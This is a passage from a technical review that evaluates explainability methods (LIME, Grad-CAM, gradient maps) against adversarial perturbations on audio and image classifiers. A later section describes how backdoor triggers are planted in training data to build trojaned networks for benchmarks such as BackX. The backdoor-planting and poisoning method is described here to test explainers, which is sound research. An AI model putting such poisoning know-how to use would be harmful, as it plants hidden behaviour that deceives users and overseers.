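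|---|---|---|---|---|
| "no sing" to "sing" | waveform | 53% | 86% | 99% |
| "no sing" to "sing" | spectrogram | 41% | 91% | 98% |
| "sing" to "no sing" | waveform | 21% | 49% | 74% |
| "sing" to "no sing" | spectrogram | 32% | 44% | 55% |

The top three segments flipped between 21% and 53% of the labels. When Praher and colleagues varied the number of segments from 1 to 20, the magnitude ranking did better than LIME at almost every number, and LIME needed nearly all 20 segments to approach 100%.

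Turning "sing" into "no sing" was harder under either ranking, possibly because a voice-like sound in one place is enough for "sing", while for "no sing" the attacker must weaken the signs of a voice wherever they occur. If so, the "no sing" perturbation works only as a whole, and a test that adds a few pieces of it will understate the value of any ranking.

The experiment that is easiest to interpret used attacks with only one altered segment. Praher and colleagues added just the largest piece of each perturbation to the clean excerpt and kept the cases in which this alone changed the label. LIME's top-ranked segment was the altered one in fewer than half of these cases. A random pick among 20 segments would be right 5% of the time, so this rate may still be far above chance. When three or five segments were altered, LIME's top three or five rarely included all of them and sometimes included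 none. The magnitude ranking can't serve as a comparison here because the way the attacks were constructed makes it right every time.

### Why a good fidelity score proved nothing

In the one-segment cases, Praher and colleagues also compared the fidelity scores of explanations that named the altered segment with those of explanations that did not. The correct explanations scored only slightly higher on average, and the two ranges overlapped so heavily that a user could not have told from the score alone whether an explanation was correct.

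The way LIME computes the score explains much of this. The score measures only the fit to masked copies of the excerpt, and in the four-segment example a perfect fit put an untouched segment first. The copies are also very different from the excerpt. LIME normally masks each segment with probability one half, so if an excerpt has 20 segments, on average fewer than two of 8,192 copies have two or fewer segments masked. LIME gives more weight to copies closer to the original, but with the usual weighting formula and the setting that Praher and colleagues chose, a copy with half its segments masked still counts about half as much as the intact excerpt. The score therefore mostly reflects how the detector behaves when about half the excerpt is missing.

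Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measured how much an average of this kind can hide. He trained a small neural network to separate two classes of points in a plane, chose 50 locations where its output barely favoured either class, and fitted a simple formula to its outputs around each. The mean squared difference between the formula and the network was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 close to the chosen location. On average, the formula removed 74% of a constant prediction's error over the whole neighbourhood but only 26% close to the location. He did not use LIME's formula, and his two-feature problem is far simpler than one involving spectrograms. But an attack that keeps its perturbation small will often stop near a boundary between classes, where he found the poor fit.

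Two explanations with almost equal fidelity can also differ greatly in how well they rank segments. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) ran LIME on a network that sorts scanned documents into categories, and divided the pages into segments in several ways. When each block of text was a segment, the mean fidelity was 0.557. Adding the rest of the page as one more segment raised it to 0.571, the highest in the study. They then masked the segments one by one, from the most to the least important according to LIME, and averaged the network's confidence along the way. A good ranking should make this average low. The average was 0.031 without the extra segment, the best in the study, and 0.359 with it, the worst.

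### Thirteen explainers on five image networks

*Constructing adversarial examples to investigate the plausibility of explanations* (Hoedt, Praher and colleagues, 2022, *Neural Computing and Applications*) extended the audio work to images. It covers AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet-50, DenseNet161 and Inception v3, five classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The attacks could alter every pixel and succeeded on more than 49,800 of 50,000 images for each network. The researchers computed explanations for about a tenth of these.

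The 13 explainers were LIME, three gradient methods (the plain gradient, guided backpropagation, and integrated gradients with a black baseline), and nine smoothed versions of the gradient methods, three for each. Smoothing computes a map for each of 25 noisy copies of the image, then takes the average of the maps, the average of their squared values, or their variance.

Hoedt and colleagues thought the earlier pixel comparison might have been unfair to gradient methods. A gradient map can have most of its strong pixels around the right region and still leave gaps between them, whereas LIME fills in whole patches. They therefore averaged the absolute pixel scores within each segment, so that every explainer ranked the same units. They did this once with 16 equal squares and once with superpixels from the SLIC algorithm. As in the audio study, they added the perturbation in the top three segments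 to the clean image and counted how often the label changed. Each cell below gives the label-flip rate in percent, first with superpixels and then with squares.

| Network | LIME | Integrated gradients | Plain gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 68.5 / 41.1 | 52.2 / 38.9 | 57.8 / 41.5 | 60.2 / 43.8 |
| VGG16 | 55.4 / 28.1 | 40.9 / 27.7 | 40.6 / 27.7 | 49.4 / 31.8 |
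| ResNet-50 | 44.7 / 17.5 | 27.2 / 15.6 | 27.1 / 15.4 | 36.2 / 17.6 |
| DenseNet161 | 37.8 / 13.9 | 22.4 / 13.0 | 22.8 / 12.3 | 19.4 / 9.3 |
| Inception v3 | 40.9 / 15.1 | 28.1 / 15.0 | 26.5 / 14.5 | 27.9 / 13.0 |

Smoothing had mixed effects. On ResNet-50 with superpixels, it raised the rate for the plain gradient from 27% to about 35% but lowered the rate for guided backpropagation from 36% to about 33%.

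Hoedt and colleagues observe that explainers do better on simpler networks, especially AlexNet. However, their attack could change each pixel of an AlexNet image by up to 0.10, twice the limit for the other four networks. Three segments of a stronger perturbation are more likely to change the label whichever explainer chose them, so the better results on AlexNet may be partly due to the stronger attack.

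They repeated the one-segment experiment on images. Every explainer missed the altered segment in most cases, though results were slightly better for superpixels than for squares.

### The choice of segments

For LIME on DenseNet161 under the same attack, the label-flip rate was 37.8% with superpixels and 13.9% with squares. This is partly because images had fewer superpixels than squares. The researchers asked SLIC for 16 superpixels, but it returned about 11 on average. Three segments therefore cover roughly 27% of an image divided into superpixels and 19% of one divided into squares, so the three superpixels contain more of the perturbation.

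Hoedt and colleagues also compared squares and superpixels using equal percentages of segments. The gradient methods then did better with squares, so their apparent gain from superpixels came from using a larger share of the segments. LIME still did better with superpixels.

A likely reason for LIME's large lead with superpixels is that they differ in size. LIME's weight reflects the effect of masking a whole segment, which tends to be greater for larger segments. The gradient methods' scores were averaged per pixel, so larger segments had no advantage. LIME would therefore tend to choose bigger superpixels and add more of the perturbation to the clean image. The results for squares, which are all the same size, fit this account, because LIME's lead disappears and guided backpropagation does slightly better on AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50. The lead with superpixels is therefore weak evidence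 that LIME better identifies what the network used.

Segments also limit what an explanation can show. Some of the documents that Telnoff and colleagues studied carry an identification code that reveals the category, and earlier work had shown that networks often rely on these codes. In a sample of 60 documents, LIME ranked the code first in 15 when the segments followed the blocks of text. With SLIC superpixels, the code was among the top five segments in only 5 of those 15 documents. In the other ten, its average rank was about 39, because the superpixels merged the small code with the surrounding background. A perturbation that depends on a small patch could disappear from an explanation in the same way.

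An attack may alter the segments themselves. Hoedt and colleagues computed their superpixels from the attacked images, and *LIMEcraft* (2021) warns that noise can change the shapes and sizes of superpixels, and therefore the areas that LIME marks as relevant.

### Why the magnitude ranking did well on audio

On audio, the magnitude ranking almost always beat LIME. Hoedt and colleagues report that on images, the explainers did at least as well as the magnitude ranking. All of them slightly outperformed it on AlexNet and Inception v3, but only LIME did on DenseNet161. This doesn't necessarily mean that explainers work better on images, because the two kinds of attack differ greatly in how easily the magnitude ranking can find the attacked segments.

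The audio attack looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + \alpha\, L(x+\delta),$$

where $L$ is the loss for the wrong answer and $\alpha$ sets its importance relative to the size of the perturbation. At a minimum the derivative is zero, so that $\delta_i = -\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\,\partial L/\partial x_i$. The attack makes large changes where the loss is steep and small changes elsewhere. To a first approximation, the change in one segment $S$ lowers the loss by

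$$-\sum_{i\in S}\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\,\delta_i = \frac{2}{\alpha}\sum_{i\in S}\delta_i^2 ,$$

which is proportional to the squared size of the perturbation in that segment. The magnitude ranking orders segments by this same quantity. If an attack on the spectrogram comes close to the minimum, the ranking is thus also an estimate of which segments contributed most.

The image attack has no such penalty. At each step it moves every pixel by the same amount, however steep the slope is there, and a pixel stops only when it reaches a fixed limit. The perturbation therefore ends up about equally large everywhere. This makes the magnitude ranking close to arbitrary for equal squares, while for superpixels it mostly reflects their size.

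*Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks* provides evidence for this from image networks. It compares attacks that penalise the squared size of the perturbation with attacks that only limit the largest change to a pixel. The regions with large perturbations were usually also the ones that mattered most to the attacker when the attack used the penalty, but usually not when it used only the limit. In one portrait, the limit-only perturbation covered the whole image evenly, while the important regions were concentrated on the face. The important regions were similar for both attacks. Their importance maps had a mean overlap of 0.68 to 0.76, depending on the network and dataset, where 1 means the maps are identical. The mean overlap between their maps of perturbation size was 0.47 to 0.67.

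The explainers' success against the magnitude ranking on images is therefore only weak evidence in their favour. Hoedt and colleagues chose the simpler attack for images to save computing time. Running the penalised attack on the same images would show whether the difference between audio and images is real.

### Two verdicts on similar evidence

Göpfert and colleagues reported in 2019 that explainers recover a substantial part of an attacked region, while the two later papers reported that explainers often fail. Yet the results on images largely agree. Hoedt and colleagues also found that, with superpixels, LIME did better than guided backpropagation, which did better than the plain gradient, on four of the five networks, including the Inception v3 used in the earlier study.

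The verdicts differ mainly because the tests use different standards. The 2019 study tested which explainer came closest to the altered region and whether it did better than random pixels, using an overlap score that gives partial credit. An explanation that covers 60% of the altered region and nothing else gets an index of 0.6. The same explanation fails the label-flip test if the perturbation in that 60% does not change the label.

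The attacks also differed. Göpfert and colleagues concentrated the whole perturbation in one region, so a few well-placed superpixels could contain most of it. In the main experiments of the later studies, the perturbation could cover the entire input, so even the best three segments contain only a fraction of it.

### Whether the explainers missed the real cause

Hoedt and colleagues conclude that explainers struggle to find the parts of an input that are "really relevant for a system's prediction". This is a stronger claim than saying that explainers miss what the attacker changed. It depends on the label-flip test measuring the same thing as the explainers, which it does not do for at least one of them, LIME.

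Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, worked out what LIME's weights converge to when it uses very many copies. In the simplest case, in which all copies count equally, their result amounts to

$$w_j = \mathbb{E}[f \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid z_j = 0],$$

the model's average output on copies that keep segment $j$ minus its average output on copies that mask it. The label-flip test compares the clean content of a segment with its attacked content, while everything outside the chosen segments stays clean. LIME compares the attacked content with a filling, while about half of the other segments are masked too.

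This explains why LIME did well on the drawings. The excerpts originally contained no voice, so masking a segment with a drawing on it removed the reason for the "sing" prediction and little else that mattered. When the perturbation is inaudible, masking a segment mainly removes the music.

The formula also shows how LIME can undervalue a segment. Garreau and Mardaoui note that the weight may be close to zero if the filling resembles the original content, even when the segment matters. For example, *Inpainting Insights* (2026) tried eight simple rules for choosing a replacement colour on a photograph of a band-aid, and LIME did not rank the band-aid first with any of them.

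Segments that cause a prediction only jointly also get small weights. Suppose a model outputs 1 if all of $p$ particular segments are present, and 0 otherwise. A copy that keeps one of these segments also keeps the other $p-1$ with probability $1/2^{p-1}$, and the model always outputs 0 for a copy that masks it, so each segment gets a weight of $1/2^{p-1}$. Garreau and Mardaoui confirmed this pattern on images of handwritten digits. With five segments, each weight is about 0.06, so an untouched segment that raises the output by 0.1 by itself would rank above all five.

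Praher and colleagues also tried filling with zeros and with the lowest value in the spectrogram, and the audio results looked similar. But none of these fillings is neutral. *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* (García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tested fillings on newer audio classifiers that recognise 527 kinds of sound. When every part of a clip was replaced with its average level at each frequency, a transformer-based classifier gave "mains hum" as its top answer for 857 of 1,100 clips. With partly masked clips, between 41% and 77% of the change in the output did not lie along the line from the fully masked output to the original one. LIME tracks the score of only one class, so it cannot measure most of that change.

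Another objection is that the attacker optimises the perturbation as a whole, so its parts may not work separately. *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks* found that the pixels of a perturbation interact, so the effect of a group differs from the sum of their individual effects. If the explainer's three segments fail to change the label, perhaps no three would have changed it, in which case the explainer did not cause the failure.

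This objection largely fails for attacks that turn "no sing" into "sing". The segments ranked highest by magnitude flipped 98% or 99% of the labels, while the same number of segments chosen by LIME flipped 86% or 91%, so part of the perturbation can be enough if the segments are chosen well. For the opposite change, the magnitude ranking flipped only 55% to 74%, and it is less clear how many labels any choice of segments could flip.

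The best achievable rate on images is unknown, so LIME's 13.9% on DenseNet161 could be close to the maximum or far below it. A researcher could find out by trying every set of three squares. This would take little computation, because 16 squares contain only 560 such sets. For comparison, LIME ran the network on 512 masked copies of each image.

One could also create a new perturbation for the chosen segments instead of reusing pieces of an old one. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) scores a set of features by the size of the smallest successful adversarial perturbation confined to those features. This avoids splitting up a perturbation, but it measures how vulnerable the model is to changes in those features, not what a particular perturbation did.

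The one-segment experiment is the most convincing because each example contains a single altered segment, which is therefore both sufficient and necessary for the error relative to the clean original. LIME's top segment was the wrong one more than half the time. The audio evidence is limited, since Hoedt and colleagues count only 52 such examples in their version of the experiment, but the image results support the same conclusion for all the explainers they tried.

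Even here, LIME may have described the detector accurately. If changing one segment flips an excerpt's label, the excerpt was probably already close to the threshold. One of the unchanged segments may carry more evidence for the wrong label than the changed one, like D in the four-segment example.

If LIME had filled masked segments with the matching parts of the clean excerpt, it would have identified the altered segment every time, because no other segment could have received any weight. The failures therefore show that an explainer can miss the altered segment when it lacks the clean original. To check whether LIME at least describes the effects of masking correctly, one could mask each of the attacked excerpt's 20 segments separately and compare the drops in the detector's output with LIME's ranking.

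### Newer models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the whole experiment on current models. The closest figure comes from *IAP* (2025), a paper on an attack method. The Grad-CAM map peaked outside the altered patch in up to 81.3% of cases, with the highest rate for a Swin Transformer.

Transformers process an image as a set of patches that exchange information, and older figures do not automatically apply to them. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compared explainers on transformers and convolutional networks. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, was about as stable as the original in networks whose patches exchange information only locally, but became unstable when every patch could use information from every other. On three of the networks, both methods produced maps of only 7 by 7 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels, so a small altered patch could fall inside a single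 cell. A larger model does not solve the problem either, according to *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026), which scored how well attribution maps locate the relevant area in images such as chest radiographs.

Audio classifiers remain easy to mislead. *I Guess That's Why They Call it the Blues* (2026) shows a recording whose emotion label changed from "calm" to "sad" after an imperceptible change in amplitude and a small spike of noise. But *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) tests explanations against annotations of when a sound event occurs, rather than against attacks. It assumes that all the important segments lie within those times. Like other human markings, these annotations would make a faithful explanation look wrong if the model recognised an event by its usual background.

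Language-model researchers use a similar test for explanations written in words. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* inserts random adjectives before nouns in a text. If the model's answer changes but its new explanation doesn't mention the inserted word, the test counts the explanation as unfaithful. If the answer stays the same, the test doesn't show whether the explanation is faithful. The inserted word is the only difference between the two texts, so it must have changed the answer, just as the altered segment must have in the one-segment experiment. An explanation that cites only other words may still correctly report what supports the new answer, but it leaves out why the answer changed.

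## Planting a trigger and checking whether the explanation finds it

In an ordinary attack, untouched parts of the image can contribute as much to the error as the altered parts. Researchers can create a clearer cause by stamping a small mark, called a trigger, on some training images and relabeling those images with a class of their choice. The trained network, known as a trojaned or backdoored network, predicts that class whenever the mark appears and classifies other images normally. An explainer should then highlight the mark in any marked image.

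### Why a trigger is a firmer cause

Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, write a marked image as

$$x' = (1-M)\odot x + M\odot\Delta ,$$

where $x$ is the clean image, $\Delta$ is the pattern of the mark, and $M$ is 1 at the pixels that the mark covers and 0 elsewhere. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Nothing outside the mark changes. The same is true of an ordinary attack confined to one region, but training can make the mark much stronger evidence than anything else in the image.

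In the four-segment example, suppose that A, B and D keep their clean content and that C, whose clean contribution is 0, receives a trigger worth +10. The score rises from −3 to +7. Greying C or restoring its clean content brings the score back to −3, while greying D, which ranked first under the ordinary attack, lowers it only to +4.5. With a strong trigger, greying segments and restoring their clean content identify the same cause of the error. It is therefore fairer to expect an explainer without the clean original to find a trigger than to find an ordinary perturbation.

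An ordinary attack also usually computes its perturbation for a single image, which may already have been close to the wrong class. But a trigger has to work on images the network has never seen. In the networks that Lin and colleagues trained with a single trigger, the trigger sent 82% to 100% of test images to the chosen class. Such a trigger is sufficient for the error across many contexts, which is what Chockler and Halpern require of an explanation.

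### Seven explainers and 36 networks

Lin and colleagues planted triggers in versions of three image classifiers, VGG16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet. In 18 networks, the trigger was a grey square 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide, either in the bottom right corner or at a random position. Another 18 networks learned eight triggers each, which differed in texture, colour or shape, and each trigger led to a different class. The researchers added triggers to copies of 100 ImageNet photographs and generated explanations for the copies that the networks misclassified.

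They tested the plain gradient, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, the product of the last two (Guided Grad-CAM), occlusion, LIME and feature ablation, which masks groups of pixels on a fixed grid. An edge detector outlined the strongest area of each map, and the smallest rectangle around all the edges became the highlighted region. Three measures then compared this box with the trigger:

- The overlap score is again the Jaccard index, here for the box and the trigger.
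- The recovery rate comes from a recovery test. The researchers replaced the pixels in the box with those of the clean image and counted how often the correct label returned.
- The recovery difference is $\|x-\hat{x}\|_0/\|x\|_0$, where $\hat{x}$ is the restored image and $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts non-zero entries. It is roughly the share of the image that still differs from the clean original.

The recovery rate tests whether the alteration in the highlighted region is necessary for the error, with the clean original as the reference, whereas the label-flip rate tests sufficiency. The recovery rate also adds the stricter requirement that the correct label return. The table gives overlap and recovery for two of the networks.

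| Explainer | ResNet-50, 20-pixel corner trigger: overlap | Recovery rate | VGG16, 60-pixel corner trigger: overlap | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Occlusion | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Feature ablation | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
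| LIME | 0.57 | 0.97 | 0.43 | 0.60 |

On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM has the worst overlap and the best recovery rate. An oversized box can produce this result. The trigger covers 400 pixels, so a box that contains all of it and has an overlap of 0.16 must cover 2,500 pixels, the area of a square 50 pixels wide. Restoring that square removes the whole trigger but also restores 2,100 pixels of background unnecessarily. Grad-CAM tends to produce large boxes because a single cell of its coarse map, usually 32 pixels wide in ResNet-50, is larger than the trigger.

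An overlap of 0.16 can come from an oversized box that covers the whole trigger, or from an undersized one that covers only 64 of the trigger's 400 pixels and nothing else. The recovery difference distinguishes the two. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, it is 0 for the oversized box and about 0.007 for the undersized one, which leaves 336 altered pixels in place. Lin and colleagues report that Grad-CAM's recovery difference was low on ResNet-50 because its boxes covered the trigger. On VGG16 and AlexNet, Grad-CAM highlighted only a small area inside the trigger, and the error often remained.

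The recovery difference has two weaknesses. A box around the entire image would score a perfect 0, and its recovery rate would be perfect too if the network classified the clean images correctly. Only the overlap score penalises such a box. The measure also divides by the size of the image, not the trigger, so an explainer that completely misses a 20-pixel trigger scores about 0.008, while one that completely misses a 60-pixel trigger scores about 0.072. Lin and colleagues found that the recovery difference rises with trigger size and concluded that explainers are not effective at detecting large triggers. But an explainer that found the same share of every trigger would also show a ninefold rise between these sizes. The recovery rates are better evidence for their conclusion. For LIME on VGG16 with a corner trigger, the rates fell from 0.98 to 0.75 to 0.60 as the trigger grew, but the plain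 gradient did better on larger triggers in several networks.

Lin and colleagues conclude that only LIME can uncover the entire trigger. It had the highest recovery rate for 8 of the 18 single-trigger networks and 14 of the 18 multiple-trigger networks. But its mean overlap with the triggers never exceeded 0.57 for single triggers or 0.70 for multiple ones, so the conclusion depends on using recovery rate as the measure.

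The recovery rate can be low even when the explainer highlights the right place. In one AlexNet example, the box matched the trigger almost perfectly, but the thin strip of trigger outside it was enough to keep the wrong label, so the strip and the rest of the trigger were duplicate causes. The explainer's settings also matter. Occlusion moves its window in fixed steps, and its overlap with a 60-pixel trigger on VGG16 fell from 0.54 when the trigger was in the corner to 0.10 when it was placed at random.

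### The BackX benchmark

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, propose a more elaborate trigger test called BackX. They begin with four criteria for any test of explainers:

- Functional mapping invariance: the test must not change the model that it is meant to explain.
- Input distribution invariance: the test inputs must resemble the ones the model was trained on, since a model may respond oddly to unfamiliar images.
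- Attribution verifiability: the correct attribution must be known.
- Metric sensitivity: the score must change when the attribution changes.

BackX does not draw a box. It selects the $k$ per cent of pixels that the explainer scores highest and restores exactly those. If $\tilde{x}$ is the marked image, $x$ the clean one and $S^{(k)}$ a mask that equals 1 at the selected pixels, the recovered sample is

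$$\hat{x} = \tilde{x}\odot(1-S^{(k)}) + x\odot S^{(k)} .$$

Every explainer restores the same number of pixels, so none can gain an advantage by highlighting a larger area. Yang and colleagues vary $k$ and record how often the network still gives the trigger's class. A good explainer makes this rate fall quickly. They also measure trigger recall, the share of the trigger's pixels that the selection contains:

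$$\mathrm{TR} = \frac{|S^{(k)}\cap S^*|}{|S^*|},$$

where $S^*$ is the true trigger region.

A third measure uses logits, the network's scores for the classes before it converts them into probabilities. Let $f_{\tilde y}$ be the logit of the trigger's class and $f_y$ that of the correct class. Two fractions describe how far the restoration has progressed:

$$\Delta_{\tilde y} = \frac{f_{\tilde y}(\hat x)-f_{\tilde y}(x)}{f_{\tilde y}(\tilde x)-f_{\tilde y}(x)}, \qquad \Delta_{y} = \frac{f_{y}(\hat x)-f_{y}(\tilde x)}{f_{y}(x)-f_{y}(\tilde x)} .$$

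Before any restoration, $\Delta_{\tilde y}$ is 1 and $\Delta_y$ is 0. After complete restoration, the values are reversed. The fractional logit change is the average of $\Delta_y^2 + (1-\Delta_{\tilde y})^2$ over the test images, which is 0 at the start and 2 at the end.

Suppose that the trigger raises the logit of its own class from 2 to 12 and lowers that of the correct class from 10 to 5. An explainer's pixels then bring the trigger's class to 4 and the correct class to 6. Both $\Delta_{\tilde y}$ and $\Delta_y$ are 0.2, and the score is $0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68$, where the 0.64 comes from suppressing the wrong class. Yang and colleagues include both parts because an explainer built on adversarial attacks might suppress the wrong class without bringing back the right one. But because the parts are squared, the score would be the same if the correct class had fallen to 4 instead of rising to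 6, making $\Delta_y$ −0.2. The two fractions are therefore more informative separately, and the paper also plots them separately.

### The ranking of nine explainers

Yang and colleagues tested nine explainers on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and ImageNet. Grad-CAM and FullGrad enlarge coarse maps from inside the network. Three others use gradients at the pixels: the plain gradient, Guided Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. The remaining four are integrated gradients and three variants that use different baselines or paths (IG-Uniform, AGI and LPI).

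The paper presents the ranking as curves rather than a single score. With visible triggers, SmoothGrad and AGI were best at locating the important pixels, although AGI was unstable. Gradient methods did best on CIFAR-10, while integration methods did best on traffic signs and were more consistent across datasets. Grad-CAM and FullGrad generally did worst, though Guided Grad-CAM did considerably better than Grad-CAM alone. All nine explainers were better at weakening the prediction of the trigger's class than at restoring the correct one. Making triggers more visible did not make them easier to find.

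This ranking depends on several choices. Gradient methods did better when Yang and colleagues ignored the signs of the scores, and Grad-CAM did better when it explained probabilities instead of logits. They gave each family the settings that had worked well for it on the same benchmark, so the ranking compares families already tuned to the test. They left out LIME, SHAP (a family of methods that approximate Shapley values) and occlusion because they considered them unreliable and computationally demanding, so the benchmark doesn't test LIME's lead in the earlier study.

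BackX also uses invisible triggers that a second network generates separately for each image. With these triggers, Grad-CAM and FullGrad were competitive with the finer methods on CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs. Yang and colleagues excluded ImageNet from this part because restoring randomly chosen pixels easily broke the trigger. Choosing pixels at random is a control that doesn't use the model, so when it succeeds, an explainer's success on the same task is not evidence that the explainer works.

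### Whether the trigger alone changed the prediction

Yang and colleagues object that Lin and colleagues' benchmark does not guarantee that the change in prediction is "solely attributable" to the trigger. In one sense, both groups' benchmarks guarantee this, because the images with and without the trigger are otherwise identical.

The objection is stronger if it means that the mark should produce the chosen class on any image. In the 2020 networks with eight triggers, the marks succeeded on 36% to 99% of images, so their effect sometimes depended heavily on the rest of the picture. The BackX triggers are more reliable. When the researchers poisoned a tenth of the training data, visible marks sent 98.7% to 100% of images to the chosen class across the three datasets. The same marks did so in under 1% of cases in networks without the backdoor, so their effect comes from the training and not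 simply from resembling the chosen class. Poisoning barely reduced the networks' accuracy on clean images.

These figures do not show that the other pixels contribute nothing to the chosen class. The visible triggers are half-transparent in the main experiments, so the marked pixels contain some of the original picture. A direct check would be to show the network the trigger without the picture. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) ran this kind of check on four types of backdoor. For BadNet, which stamps a fixed mark on the image, and Dynamic, the network made the same decision from the trigger information alone as from the full image. For InputAware and WaNet, the decisions varied considerably. WaNet warps the whole picture slightly, so its effect depends on the picture. Neither of the two trigger types in BackX was among the four.

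BackX thus shows more convincingly than the 2020 benchmark that the mark controls the answer, but it does not show that the mark is the only evidence for the answer, or how important each pixel of the mark is. Trigger recall gives every pixel equal weight, although the network may have learned to recognise only a corner or an edge. Yang and colleagues also concede that partly restored images still have some distribution shift, and they score BackX as meeting 3.5 of the four criteria.

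### Forcing a network to use a planted feature

Planting a feature in the training data doesn't guarantee that the network learns it. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) showed this with two training images, one for each class. Each contained a large object in the centre and another near the edge, and either object was enough to tell the classes apart. The trained network was always right when given only the edge objects, but no better than chance (50%) when given only the central ones. If explanations had been scored on whether they highlighted both objects, one that correctly highlighted only the edge object would have lost marks.

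Zhou and colleagues avoid this by making every other feature useless for predicting the label. They took photographs of two bird species and reassigned the labels, keeping each with probability $r$ and switching it otherwise. They then added a blur, a watermark or another artefact to all images with one of the new labels. Without the artefact, no classifier's expected accuracy can exceed $\max(r, 1-r)$, which is 50% when $r = 0.5$. A network that reaches 95% accuracy on a large test set must therefore be using the artefact.

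They trained 100 such networks, and 70% exceeded 95% accuracy. For an explainer with scores $s_i$, they measured the share of attribution inside the region $F$ where the artefact can appear:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|} .$$

Nearly 100% of an explainer's attribution should fall on pixels that could help the network. SHAP did best of the five explainers tested, placing an average of 69% in these regions, which covered 40% of the image. That is better than the 40% a uniform map would get, but almost a third of SHAP's attribution fell on pixels that could not help the network. The explainers also tended to find a watermark more easily when it was present than when its absence was the reason for the answer. A method such as LIME has nothing to mask when the watermark is absent.

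The definition of the correct region must also allow for networks that rely on the absence of an artefact. Suppose that one class always has a watermark at the top and the other always has one at the bottom. A network could recognise the second class just by checking that the top is empty. Counting only the bottom watermark as correct would then reject a correct explanation, so Zhou and colleagues accept the union of all places where any artefact may appear. This union covers everything that could be relevant, so attribution outside it is clearly wrong. Attribution inside it may also be wrong, because a network may use only part of the region.

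The same researchers applied this idea to beer reviews. They assigned labels at random, then changed every article to "the" in one class and to "a" in the other. The classifier reached more than 97% accuracy, so it must have used the articles. Its attention weights determine how much each word contributes to the network's summary of the review, and some researchers read such weights as explanations. The articles received 8.6% of the total weight, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

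Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers do a "dry run" before explaining a real model. They should train a model that must use a known feature, then check whether the explainer highlights that feature.

### Marks that the user does not expect

A researcher who plants a trigger knows where to look for it on the map, but most users don't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this problem using visible signals, such as a hospital tag on X-rays of hands, and using a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on a signal if adding the signal moved more than 85% of images from other classes into the class associated with it. In a normal network, no signal moved more than 10% of these images.

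The explainers highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but often also when the network ignored it. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that showed only the tag, using a visual similarity score where 1 means identical. On photographs of dogs, the plain gradient scored 0.71 for the network that used the tag and 0.76 for the normal network. All the explainers did poorly at revealing reliance on the blur.

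False alarms of this kind could inflate the results of trigger experiments. A grey square on a photograph has sharp edges, and an explainer that reacts to edges may highlight it whether or not it affects the network's prediction. Lin and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both score maps from trojaned networks. Running the same explainers on a normal network, using images with the same mark, would show how much of their success doesn't depend on the trigger's influence. Such controls matter because, according to *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), earlier tests generally found that attribution methods often struggle to beat trivial baselines.

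Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a dog classifier. Without an explanation, the median rating for a classifier that relied on an irrelevant signal was 4. With SmoothGrad maps it was 3, whether or not participants had been told about possible irrelevant signals. The only group that clearly rejected the classifier, with a median of 2, had been told about such signals and used TCAV, which tests a model's dependence on a concept chosen by the user.

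Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute part of this evidence. In a simple task with drawn shapes, they showed that a map of pure noise scores 0.965 on the similarity measure for known signals, where a perfect map scores 1. The gap between 0.71 and 0.76 may therefore mean little. As an alternative, they trained 100 networks that use a planted signal and 100 that do not, then trained a separate classifier to identify a network's group from its attribution maps. On unseen networks, the classifier was right in 80% of cases when the signal was a small square, 83% when it was a stripe and 72% when it was noise over the whole image. Guessing would be right in 50% of cases.

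The maps thus contain information about the signal, though often in a form that people can't see. This gives the explainers only limited support, because the classifier learned what to look for from many networks whose reliance on the signal was already known. Someone examining a single unfamiliar network has no such collection. An imperceptible attack is also more like the noise or the blur than the hospital tag.

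### Networks with weights set by hand

All these experiments rely on a trained network's behaviour to infer what the network uses. Zhang and colleagues didn't need to infer this, because they chose their networks' weights directly. Their main network takes an image with patches of several colours on a plain background and outputs the patch colour that covers the most pixels. It has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, and is built from the same kinds of components as ordinary image networks.

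To recognise a colour, the network has to test whether a number equals a given value. For whole numbers, the function

$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

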